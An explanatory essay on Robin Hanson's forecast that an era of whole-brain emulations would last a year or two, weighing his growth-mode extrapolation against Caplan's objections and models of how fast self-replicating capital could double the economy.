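# How long an era of whole-brain emulations would last, and what would end it

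## What is an emulation era, and what would count as its end?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular human brain into software. An emulation would reproduce that brain's workings closely enough to behave as the person would. It would know the person's friends, hold the same grudges and do the same job about as well. Nobody has made one yet. If emulations became cheap, employers could run as many as they had computers for, and most of the world's work would pass from people to emulations. An emulation era is the period in which recognisably human emulations do most of the world's work.

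In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates that such an era would last a year or two ("em" is short for "emulation"). He adds in the book's *Introduction* that this period would feel like millennia to those living through it. This is possible because an emulated brain could run much faster than a biological one.

### How an emulation would be made

Making an emulation takes a scan, a model and a computer. The scan records the cells of one brain, their types and the connections between them. It has to be very fine, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brains they record. The model, which neuroscientists would supply, describes how each type of cell changes state when signals reach it. The computer repeatedly applies the model to every recorded cell while exchanging signals with a robotic or simulated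 body. Hanson (1994) warned in *If Uploads Come First* that an emulation without such a link to a world would likely go mad.

Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how its wiring produces its abilities. Hanson compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can study the old program, guess how it works and rewrite it, or can write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one and run the program without understanding it. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulating a brain needs cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and signal-processing models of every kind of brain cell. None of these was good enough at the time, but he thought all of them probably would be within roughly a century.

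The plan for whole-brain emulation relies on the assumption that, below some level of detail, the brain's workings do not affect behaviour, much as the path of each electron in a calculator does not affect the sum it displays. Hanson argued in 1994 that such a level should exist, because physics is local and brain states survive small disturbances, though he allowed that it might be hard to identify. If behaviour depended on single molecules, emulations could be possible but need so much computing that they would be too expensive to employ.

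### Copies, speeds and saved states

Once a brain is software, its owner can copy it. Loading the same brain state onto a second computer creates a second person with the same memories and skills, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a copy can start work at once, so the population can grow as fast as factories make computers and someone pays for them. All the copies descended from one scanned person form a clan. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He also expects most working copies to split off for a task of a few hours and then end or retire.

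An emulation can also run faster or slower than a brain. Hanson's plausible range in the *Introduction* goes from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and over that range the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed. One emulation at 1,000 times human speed therefore costs as much as 1,000 emulations at human speed and provides the same number of hours of thought. The fast emulation does its thinking in sequence, which suits a long chain of reasoning, while the 1,000 slower ones think in parallel. Hanson takes about 1,000 times human speed as typical.

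An emulation's state can be saved as a file. Hanson calculates that emulations could afford to archive a copy at least every five minutes of their own time. A destroyed worker could then be restored with only minutes of memory lost, and a team could replace a lovesick colleague with a version saved before the trouble began. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Anna Salamon suggests that an emulation could save itself at a moment of peak productivity and reboot from that file whenever the mood fades. She notes that a dictator could use the same method to keep other people's goals fixed. Saved states would also let experimenters test one change after another from an identical starting point, which is impossible with a living brain.

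### What the scenario assumes

Hanson's 1994 essay drew on his nine years in AI research, which had given him the impression that designing intelligence from scratch was one of the hardest tasks engineers could face. He thought computers might therefore match the brain's raw power long before anyone could program them to think. If neuroscientists meanwhile learned how small units of the brain behave, people could copy brains before they could design intelligence, even without understanding the brain's larger organisation. He called the copies "uploads" and expected their population to explode and wages then to fall.

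He gave no figure for the era's length, saying only that "the upload era may last a long time, at least subjectively". He returned to the subject in *Economics of brain emulation* (2008). The 2016 book expanded the essay into a detailed baseline scenario, which applies standard physics and social science to a world of emulations and gives a length for the era.

The baseline needs three things to hold.

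- Emulations are cheap, so that hiring one costs less than hiring a human for almost any job. Hanson usually also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, without which cheap copies might stay few.
- They arrive before non-emulation AI, meaning AI that nobody made by copying a brain, can do all human work. Hanson judged from the pace of AI research before 2016 that the field would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations came.
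- Brains remain poorly understood. Engineers can then make only tweaks, small changes comparable to a drug or minor surgery. Hanson allows for a good many of these, about 1,000 useful ones by the time competition has pushed wages down close to the cost of hardware, but no redesign.

The second and third conditions both hold because people do not know how minds work, and so can neither write one from scratch nor rebuild a copied one. The era lasts while both remain true, so it is roughly the interval between being able to copy a brain and being able to understand one. These assumptions are open to question, because the era's inhabitants would include very fast scientists with good reason to study themselves. Salamon says that emulation "is not a stable state", arguing that if human researchers can design a general AI, emulated ones can do it faster.

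### Three ways to measure "how long"

Objective time is time by the calendar. Subjective time is time as an emulation experiences it, and the conversion is a multiplication:

subjective time = objective time × running speed relative to a human brain.

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and a century in 36.5 days. Salamon applies the same arithmetic to an arms race. She says the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the nuclear bomb. With emulations at that speed, a four-year lead would give a country four thousand years of thinking time.

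The conversion holds for only one speed, and emulations would run at many. A retired emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would experience an objective year as less than nine hours, while ordinary humans would experience it as a full year. Hanson also expects typical speeds to rise at first and later fall. His descriptions of the era's subjective length are correspondingly loose. His book gives it in one place as "several millennia", although a year or two at exactly 1,000 times human speed comes to one or two millennia. He had already decided in 1994 that the fast emulations' experience of time should count, because if many emulations are fast, the fast ones will write the history, and history "cares little about how many times the earth spins".

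Economists also measure an era by how many times the world economy doubles its output. The doubling time is the objective time that one doubling takes, currently roughly fifteen years. Hanson's *Introduction* suggests it would be a month or so in an economy of emulations. The economy would then double twelve times in a year, multiplying output about 4,000 times, which would take 180 years at today's pace.

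These measures diverge because each tracks the progress of different activities. Proving a theorem takes subjective time, so a faster mind finishes it sooner by the calendar. Pouring concrete or growing a cell culture takes objective time, and the wait seems very long to a fast emulation. Building up a stock of machines and useful inventions may track the size of the economy more closely than either. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about how long the era will last. Those who think the decisive research is mostly thought will expect it to end sooner by the calendar than those who think the research needs laboratories, factories and a much larger economy.

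### The candidate endings

Five kinds of event could bring the era to a close.

- Non-emulation AI ends it by doing human work more cheaply than emulations can.
- Self-modifying minds end it when the emulations doing most of the work have redesigned themselves so far that they leave the human range of abilities or motives.
- Superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, end it when they displace individuals as the agents that compete and decide.
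- Collapse ends it when war, revolution or some other breakdown destroys the computers or the order that keeps them running.
- A deliberate halt ends it when an authority with the power to enforce its rules forbids emulations on the scale that the economy depends on.

In 1994, Hanson named AI and substantial redesign as endings of the era, and added that redesign might include merging distinct copies or splitting off parts of minds. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) introduced the term "superorganism" in this sense and argues that evolutionary pressure on related copies would favour such groups. Hanson mentions collapse mainly as a danger to humans and retired emulations, whose long lives depend on a stable civilisation. He also observed that without a world government or strong agreements between states, a ban would only delay emulation until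 some other country developed it. Anyone who wants to shut the era down after it has begun faces the same obstacle.

Some halts would prolong the era instead of ending it. Salamon thinks a world of emulations leads either to general AI or to a "stable cessation of research". If research stopped while emulations kept working, none of the events listed above would have happened, and the era would continue for as long as the halt did.

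### Where the line falls

A collapse would give the era a clear end date, but self-modification might not, because emulations could gradually change into something else. A clan's engineers might weaken the wish for children, then dull the interest in art and sex, then enlarge a brain region that helps with planning. Hanson expects changes of roughly this sort. He thinks the brain's complexity makes the complete loss of a major human capacity unlikely, and that the features that support social life, or that humans share with most mammals, will last longest. Many people today have no wish for children and no interest in art, so no single step clearly makes the emulations something other than human. A strict observer might say the era ends when the brain region is enlarged, while a lenient one might wait until the emulations can no longer hold a conversation that a human could follow.

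Selection also makes the era's end harder to define, because it can change a population without anyone editing a mind. In the 1994 essay, the values of the few early volunteers most willing to work for very little soon become dominant. Each worker is a faithful copy of a real person, but the population is unlike any society that has existed. This still meets the definition of an emulation era, because each worker remains recognisably human. A superorganism poses another difficulty, because each of its members might pass for human while the group acts as an entity unlike any human.

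In deciding whether the era has ended, it makes more sense to ask whether an emulation's mind would still be human if someone slowed it down than to count its speed. An emulation that does almost three years' work in a day is, in one sense, already outside the human range of abilities, so if speed counted, the era would end as soon as it began. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, skip over this distinction when they call it inevitable that emulation will lead to superintelligence, a mind far beyond the brightest humans. One of their reasons is that an emulation would have a perfect memory. But a faithful copy of a forgetful person would also be forgetful unless it was altered, and how soon such alterations would come is the point in dispute.

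An economic test for the end of the era seems clearer, but it could miss a major change in the emulations themselves. Hanson told Horgan that the era runs until the economy "changes yet again to something new", and a jump in the growth rate would show up in statistics. But in his blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he points out that writing and the computer each prepared the way for a new era without changing growth rates when they appeared. He guesses that something similar might appear in the middle of the emulation era, perhaps a language for brain states that lets emulations share thoughts directly, though he calls this crude speculation from three data points. If it happened, growth would continue as before while the workers steadily became less like separate people.

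The choice of threshold matters more if the era is short. At 1,000 times human speed, two observers who place the end three subjective centuries apart disagree by about 110 calendar days. That difference is negligible in an era of ten thousand objective years, but it is a large fraction of an era that lasts a year or two. The beginning is also unclear. Hanson told Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the changeover to emulations, when it comes, could happen within just five years. One observer might start counting when the first emulation earns a wage, and another when emulations do most of the world's work, so their start dates could differ by more than the entire length he gives the era.

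## Where does the estimate of one or two years come from?

Hanson's estimate of one or two years comes from economic history. He works out how fast the economy grew in each of the three eras so far (foraging, farming and industry) and how much it grew before the next era took over, then assumes that the era after ours will follow the same pattern. He separately guesses that emulations will drive that era. The calculation uses no facts about brains or computers, so it would give the same length for an era driven by some other technology.

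### The pattern in past growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, began with a history of world output compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long. Because nobody kept accounts for most of that period, De Long inferred early output from population. Most people lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago, so output grew roughly in proportion to population. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates reaching back two million years. The resulting 54 data points fitted a sequence of growth modes, which are periods with a roughly fixed doubling time, separated by fairly quick switches to a much faster mode.

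| Era | Doubling time in the book | Doubling time in the paper's preferred model | Doublings of output in that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

Two regularities matter for the forecast. Each switch to a new era made growth about 60 to 250 times faster, and output doubled a similar number of times in each era, which the book rounds to seven to ten. Each era therefore multiplied output by about 130 to 1,000.

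### Working out the next era

The length of the era is its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Its doubling time is estimated by dividing the industrial doubling time, 15 years, by a past speed-up in growth. By the book's figures, growth became 250 times faster in the change from foraging to farming and 67 times faster in the change from farming to industry. These speed-ups give doubling times of 22 and 82 days, so ten doublings would take between seven months and a little over two years.

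The forecast depends heavily on the industrial doubling time, which enters the calculation twice if the most recent speed-up is the one repeated. A shorter industrial doubling time means both a faster starting point and a bigger jump from farming, so halving it divides the forecast by four. The table shows three values. The 20-year row is close to recent experience, since world output doubled between 2000 and 2019 according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

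| Industrial doubling time | Speed-up repeated | Next doubling time | Seven doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 250 | 29 days | 7 months | 10 months |
| 20 years | 50 | 146 days | 34 months | 48 months |
| 15 years | 250 | 22 days | 5 months | 7 months |
| 15 years | 67 | 82 days | 19 months | 27 months |
| 6.3 years | 246 | 9 days | 2 months | 3 months |
| 6.3 years | 144 | 16 days | 4 months | 5 months |

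The 6.3-year doubling time comes from how Hanson's preferred model joins one growth mode to the next. In that model, farming and industry helped each other grow, so the transition was slow and industry's contribution would not overtake the older economy's until 2020. The 15-year doubling time would then be a point partway through the fall to about six years. Growth has since slowed instead. In the list of successive doublings of world output in the essay *Hyperbolic growth*, the one that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that has taken longer still. The bottom two rows of the table therefore look the least plausible, even though they come from Hanson's preferred model.

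Hanson's published figures are only loosely consistent. In the *Introduction*, the economy doubles ten times within a year or two, or once every five to ten weeks. For the rest of the book he uses a doubling time of one month, partly because of a separate estimate of how fast factories could copy themselves. At that pace, the seven to ten doublings of a past era would take seven to ten months. A year or two of monthly doubling would multiply output by about 4,000 to 17 million (12 to 24 doublings), which is more growth than in any earlier human era. The only precedent Hanson offers for so many doublings is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about sixteen times over 550 million years.

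His forecasts have also changed. In June 1998 he announced the work in a mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which forecast a next doubling time of between one month and four years. The preferred model in the May 2000 revision gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A second model in that revision, the sum of four exponential curves, fits almost as well. Its extra curve, with a doubling time of 58 years, covers the early industrial period. If that period counts as a separate growth mode, some past speed-ups were much smaller, and the next doubling time could be between 0.05 and 4 years. Seven to ten doublings would then take between four months and forty years.

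### Counting lives instead of doublings

Hanson also points out that the eras were similar in how many people lived through them. About 20 billion people have been born since 1750. Some 50 to 100 billion were born between 10,000 years ago and 1750, and a similar number in the million or so years before that. In his chapter summaries, he lists this pattern among the reasons to expect the next era to last a year or two.

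The count of lives adds little independent evidence, because the pattern mostly follows from the other two. In a population that grows exponentially, the number of people who have ever lived is roughly the final population times the doubling time, divided by 0.69 times the average lifespan. Four million foragers, a doubling time of 250,000 years and a lifespan of thirty years give about 48 billion. If the next era multiplies the population by a few hundred and divides the doubling time by a few hundred, the total barely changes.

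It is also hard to apply to emulations. Suppose ten billion of them run at 1,000 times human speed. If every copy made for a three-hour task counts as a life, 100 billion lives go by in under two minutes. If a life instead means a subjective century and the population doubles monthly, reaching the same total takes about three months.

### A hint about what follows

*A Post-Em-Era Hint* says that a pair of innovations, one in calculation and one in communication, prepares the way for each new era and appears around the middle of the era before. Foragers acquired reasoning and language, and it's hard to imagine farming without them. Farmers acquired writing about 5,000 years ago and mathematics textbooks about 4,000 years ago, and industry needed both. Industry produced the telegraph and the digital computer, which emulations would need. Hanson's candidates for the emulation era are the language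 for brain states and a system of linked betting markets that would pool beliefs on many topics at once.

If this held, a new pair would appear some months into the era and spread through the rest of it, giving observers a rough sign that the end was coming. But the "middle" of an era covers a wide range of dates. Hanson says the industrial era has lasted 16 to 24 decades and that someone first described a computer 20 decades ago, which could be near the era's start or even before it. Computers became widespread only three decades ago. There are no dates for language and reasoning.

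### How much two transitions can show

Hanson's forecast assumes that each speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution. With only two draws, the spread of that distribution is almost unknown. If the book's speed-ups of 250 and 67 are treated as draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 50 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about two weeks to four and a half months. The slow end of the 95 per cent interval is a doubling time of about 240,000 years, roughly that of the foragers. The range in Hanson's paper is much narrower, 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, because a 6.3-year industrial doubling time brings the two human speed-ups closer together, at 246 and 144. He gets a third speed-up by treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before foraging. It falls between the other two, so it doesn't change the range, and he concedes that brain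 size isn't directly comparable with economic output.

The foraging figures are weak too, and one of the two speed-ups depends on them. For the whole period before 10,000 BC, the paper relies on two population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. An earlier draft tested how much the results depended on the data, and a mailing-list reply, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, quotes the test. De Long had multiplied recent output by four to allow for better products, an adjustment he called somewhat arbitrary. When Hanson used a version of the series without it, he found an extra mode that began around 691,000 BC and was only about ten times faster than the one before.

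Archaeologists also disagree about when the eras began. Many have placed a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which would add a transition that Hanson's scheme leaves out. In *Testing My Growth Model* he replies that his model implies a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago. He cites finds of stone-tipped spears much older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembled far later ones. Those finds count against a sudden revolution, but they would fit equally well with growth that had sped up gradually all along, and then there would be no modes to extrapolate from.

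Hanson ran a fairer test by fitting his models to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. The four-curve model forecast growth by a factor of 35 and the preferred model a factor of 22, while the actual factor was 37. The preferred model got the industrial doubling time nearly right, but it put the industrial takeover 40 years later than it did when fitted to the full data. Hanson concluded that growth rates were easier to estimate than dates.

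That is a problem for estimating the length of an era, which depends on the number of doublings as well as the rate. If the industrial era had contained as many doublings as the foraging or farming era, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996 under the preferred model.

Hanson tentatively suggests that societies grow by the fastest available way of spreading innovations, and that each faster way needs an economy of a certain size before it works. Farmers, for instance, may have needed an elaborate division of labour before specialists could form networks like the early scientific societies. This would explain why the economy has to grow before a new era can begin, but not why the thresholds should lie seven to ten doublings apart, or which event would end an emulation era. The pattern also can't continue indefinitely. Another speed-up of the same size after monthly doubling would bring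 a doubling time of three to eleven hours. Hanson accepts that physical limits must stop the sequence somewhere, but we can't tell from history whether it has one more step to go.

### Caplan's objection

Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib. Hanson had called the historical ratios weak evidence but defended them as "one of the few concrete clues available". Caplan answered that a better clue is that almost all fantastic claims are false. In Caplan's view, Hanson starts with a claim whose probability is near zero, adds a couple of flimsy arguments and ends up believing it.

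Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. He added in *Caplan Debate Status* that growth rates have twice risen more than fiftyfold in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling requires an economy to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", such as planning rules and scarce resources. He wrote that even if emulations arrived, one in a million would be a generous probability for monthly doubling, and he predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

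If one in a million is the right starting probability, Caplan's conclusion follows easily. The evidence would have to be a million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false just to bring the odds to even, and two transitions can't provide evidence that strong. But the starting probability depends on whether one compares the claim with dramatic predictions about technology, nearly all of which fail, as Caplan does, or with past growth eras, as Hanson does. Two of those eras have finished, and both gave way to much faster growth. Caplan's figure also seems too low for a probability that already takes emulations for granted, since a world where factories can make workers differs from ours in exactly the respect that matters most for growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes a more moderate position, that even someone who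 distrusts every detailed model of long-run growth should give some probability to growth speeding up again, because it has sped up a great deal over history.

Caplan's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. The switch to industry was quick compared with a thousand-year doubling time, but it still took generations, which gave laws, cities and habits time to adapt. Hanson expects the next switch to take about five years. Earlier societies overcame their obstacles, but that is poor evidence that a society could overcome new ones every few weeks.

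The disagreement over growth implies enormously different lengths for the era. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. At twice today's rate, the economy would double about every seven and a half years, and an era of seven to ten doublings would last 50 to 75 years. The same three past eras can also suggest a pace close to that. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* puts annual growth at less than a hundredth of a per cent in the stone age, a fraction of a per cent under agriculture and single digits under industry. It concludes that a fourth age would bring double-digit growth, with doublings that take years.

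### Separate modes or smooth acceleration?

Hanson's method also depends on there being real breaks between eras. The alternative is that growth has accelerated continuously because a larger economy produces more innovations, with farming and industry as bumps on one long curve. Johansen and Sornette (2000) proposed a curve of this kind in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Such curves reach infinity at a definite date. Hanson tested a simple one, which reached infinity in 2004, and found that it fitted badly, with an average error of 10 per cent against under 2 per cent for his own models.

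Roodman built a more flexible version that allows for random shocks and fitted it to output since 10,000 BC, leaving out earlier data as too conjectural. The curve fits the record well over the long run, but less well around the industrial revolution. When he fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated what came next, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Growth was again unexpectedly high up to 1870 and up to 1913, and since 1990 it has been unexpectedly low. Three high results in a row suggest that growth in the nineteenth century departed from its earlier pattern, which supports one of Hanson's two transitions.

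The evidence on farming is more mixed. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the simplest form of the smooth theory, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. It collects radiocarbon research suggesting that agriculture brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Local jumps at different dates could add up to a gradual rise worldwide. In the discussion of the paper, Garfinkel says the alternative to smooth acceleration he finds most likely is that growth within each earlier era was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling, with no steady exponential. Hanson's breaks between eras would then remain, but there would be no fixed doubling times for him to divide. Roodman says in the same discussion that he has seen no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes.

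If growth accelerates smoothly, an emulation era with the same starting speed would be shorter. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. An economy whose first doubling took a month would complete all its later doublings in about the next two months, until it reached physical limits. However, projections from such curves have a poor record of predicting dates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* projected the trend forward from different periods, and its projection from the 1300 to 1950 data put the growth explosion in the late twentieth century.

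## How far would copying and faster minds compress the era?

The main reason to expect emulations to speed up the economy is that employers can copy them. Investors could double the world's factories within a few years, but nobody can double the number of trained workers that fast, and factories produce little without workers. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, observes that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra machines would have nobody to run them. When workers are software, building more computers adds workers too, which removes this limit on investment.

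### Growth when factories make workers

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out what happens once machines can do every human task. Labour and capital become interchangeable, so output depends on their sum. The number of humans hardly changes while capital keeps growing, and before long output is simply proportional to the capital stock:

output = A × capital

growth rate = s × A − δ

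doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate

A is the output that a unit of capital produces each year, s is the share of output that people reinvest, δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and ln 2 is about 0.69. In an economy of emulations, capital includes the computers they run on as well as factories and power stations.

Suppose capital produces output worth as much as itself every two months, so that A is 6 a year. If people reinvest all of that output and nothing wears out, the economy doubles in about 1.4 months. This is less than two months because new machines start making more machines as soon as they are ready. If people reinvest half, the economy doubles in 2.8 months. Ten doublings would take 14 months in the first case and 28 in the second, close to Hanson's year or two.

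Korinek and Suh's illustration assumes capital that is much less productive. Each year it produces output worth half its value, a tenth of it wears out, and households reinvest about 56 per cent of output. Growth settles at 18 per cent a year, so one doubling takes almost four years and ten take nearly 39. The formula is the same, so most of the gap comes from how quickly capital can reproduce itself.

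### How quickly capital can copy itself

In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson estimates that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines similar in quality, quantity, variety and value to those they contain. He adds that two or three decades earlier, engineers had sketched systems that might copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months. Caplan quotes another of his examples on Econlib, a 3D printer that can print about half its own components in three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took equally long to make, or in five weeks if it took ten times longer.

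These figures leave out much of what a machine shop depends on, including the steel, electricity and electronics it buys and the building someone else put up. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* points out that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself physically is the entire economy. Estimates that include buildings and suppliers give slower growth.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note on robots that build robots, start from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital. That ratio suggests a doubling time of about two years, which they shorten to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night under better management. They also ask how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would take five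 months, but its price covers only the use of existing factories. If robots doubled every five months, new factories would have to be built in weeks, and firms that now spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years would have to recover it almost at once. Allowing for this lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, before any savings from cheaper design and management. Hanson's estimate based on machine shops needs a similar correction.

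Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* uses government tables of what 398 American industries buy from one another, the equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out. From these he calculates the fastest possible growth if people reinvest all output. The economy would double in 1.2 years if robots and computers replaced workers and operating hours stayed the same. Longer operating hours would speed this up, while poorer mines, the replacement of fossil fuels and construction delays would slow it down. Together, these changes give a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* he lets industries switch to other existing methods, such as cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and gets four to eight months, which is still several times longer than Hanson's one month.

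Smaller machines might close the gap. A reader commenting on Part 3 calculates that a full-sized machine shop with human staff would copy itself in about a year, and that one a fifth of the size, with other improvements, would take about five weeks. Most industrial processes run faster at smaller scales, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. Emulations could use such equipment more easily than humans if, as Hanson expects, some have bodies a millimetre tall. But nobody has built a miniature industrial economy, so the five-week figure is an engineering guess.

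### A model with diminishing returns

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, uses a more cautious model, in which doubling every input less than doubles output:

output = T × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

T is the general level of technology, L is human and machine labour together, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. He assumes that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and computer prices halve every two years. Before machines can replace people, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they can, output grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that a fifth of labour's original weight stays with humans, output doubles every 27 months.

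At 18 months per doubling, seven to ten doublings take 10 to 15 years. Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, and making the three exponents a fifth larger brings the doubling time below six months. On the other hand, the model ignores wear and tear and assumes new capital is ready to use as soon as someone pays for it.

Cheaper computers matter as much as copying in this model. If computer prices stopped falling, the model would give growth of 4.3 per cent a year even with unlimited machine workers, because each addition of workers and factories would produce less than the one before. Korinek and Suh's basic model doesn't have these diminishing returns, so copying alone is enough for fast growth. Which model fits an emulation economy better depends on how much of production relies on things nobody can multiply, such as land and ore.

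### What faster minds add

Speed doesn't appear in any of these formulas, which include only the total amount of work, although Slate Star Codex attributes the growth in Hanson's scenario partly to labour that runs at a thousand times human speed. Running an emulation faster means doing the same calculations in less time. Since brain cells work in parallel, the owner can do this by dividing the job among more processors. Cost therefore rises roughly in proportion to speed, and a fast workforce does no more work for the money than a slow one.

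Because an emulation's running cost is proportional to its speed, slow emulations are cheap. In one of Slate Star Codex's examples, an emulation costs $100 a year to run at human speed and ten cents a year at a thousandth of that speed. A retired emulation running at the slower speed could live indefinitely on the interest from $10 invested at 1 per cent.

Speed helps with work that can't be divided among many people. A design that takes one engineer two years would take an engineer at 1,000 times human speed about 17 and a half hours. An employer might pay for that speed if an expensive factory would sit idle until the design was ready. Physical work gains much less. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which would feel like 460 years to the fast engineer. If a project needs one year of planning and one of building, faster minds can at most halve its length, because the building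 still takes a year.

Running emulations faster would mainly give them more subjective time within the same calendar period. If the economy doubled every month, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would see it double once every 83 subjective years. That is growth of about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, much slower than people experience now. Running ten times as many emulations at a tenth of the speed would leave the calendar doubling time about the same, but each would experience a tenth as much subjective time. Faster minds would make the era end much sooner in calendar time only if its end depended mostly on thinking.

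### Hardware overhang

How suddenly the era begins depends on whether computers, scans or cell models are the last to be ready. Anders Sandberg discusses this in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Shulman. The argument is mainly about AI, but Sandberg notes that it applies to emulations too. If computing power comes last, the first emulation will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, so they will have little capacity to run a second. The population can then grow only as fast as the supply of computers. If scans or cell models come last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and the world will already have enough hardware to run many copies when emulation first works. This existing stock, called a hardware overhang, makes a late arrival more abrupt.

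If computer prices halved every two years, a twenty-year delay would make the hardware for each emulation about 1,000 times cheaper. Hanson's rough forecast of a century leaves plenty of time for such a hardware overhang to build up if computers keep improving.

An overhang supplies minds without the factories, machine tools and power stations they would work with. In Hanson's cautious model, 1,000 times as much labour with the same amount of everything else raises output by a factor of 5.6, or about two and a half doublings. A quarter or a third of the era's growth could therefore come very quickly, but the rest has to wait until more factories, machine tools and power stations are built.

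Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* estimates how long that construction would take if full automation arrived in today's American economy, which produces plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. Machinery output could double within months. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, electricity would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again, because power stations need so much capital and nearly everything else needs power. The first doubling of electricity alone would outlast Hanson's entire era. Some of this rebuilding might happen before emulations do most of the world's work, and so before the era begins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a relatively gradual start for a similar reason, since humans would have to help build the first capable robots.

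### How much would Caplan's bottlenecks slow it down?

In another post on Econlib, Caplan says the world economy will never double in a year, much less in a month. In his longer review, he mentions obstacles such as planning rules, scarce resources, the need for suitable locations, and crucial tasks that emulations do badly. These would slow growth by very different amounts.

Zoning and similar rules make investors wait. Binder gives a simple formula for the effect of a delay. If new capital starts work only after a delay of d years, and everyone reinvests everything, the growth rate g satisfies

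g = A × e^(−g × d)

A delay in opening a new factory hurts more when growth is fast, because the rest of the economy grows more before it opens. The table applies the formula to capital as productive as in the two-month example and to capital that takes a year to produce output worth as much as itself, ignoring wear and tear.

| Delay before new capital works | Ten doublings, two-month capital | Ten doublings, one-year capital |
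|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 years | 6.9 years |
| 3 months | 2.4 years | 8.5 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 9.9 years |
| 1 year | 4.8 years | 12.2 years |
| 2 years | 7.4 years | 16.3 years |

A three-month delay doubles the length of the era if capital copies itself as quickly as Hanson thinks, but lengthens it by less than 25% if copying takes a year. Delays of this size are normal. Most factories take one to two years to build, and because builders spend the money gradually, the average delay would be nearly three months even at the pace of Tesla's Shanghai factory. Expanding faster also makes each new unit of capital more expensive, which Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and economic growth, represents with adjustment costs. Caplan therefore has a strong case against monthly doubling, but ordinary building delays don't rule out doubling every year or two.

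An outright ban would have a larger effect than a delay. Binder argues that if one place forbids automated industry, a neighbour will allow it and collect the profits. Caplan anticipates this argument and replies that even the most welcoming governments impose many hurdles, especially on technologies that threaten those in power. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that standard growth models often predict explosive growth once AI can do most or all human work, but also that intense regulation could restrict it. If emulations crowd into a few very dense cities, as Hanson expects, they would need fewer willing governments than most industries do.

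Materials look like a weaker obstacle. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and that poorer ores of all kinds would slow growth by less than 3 per cent. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would lengthen his estimated doubling time from just under eleven months to about a year and a half.

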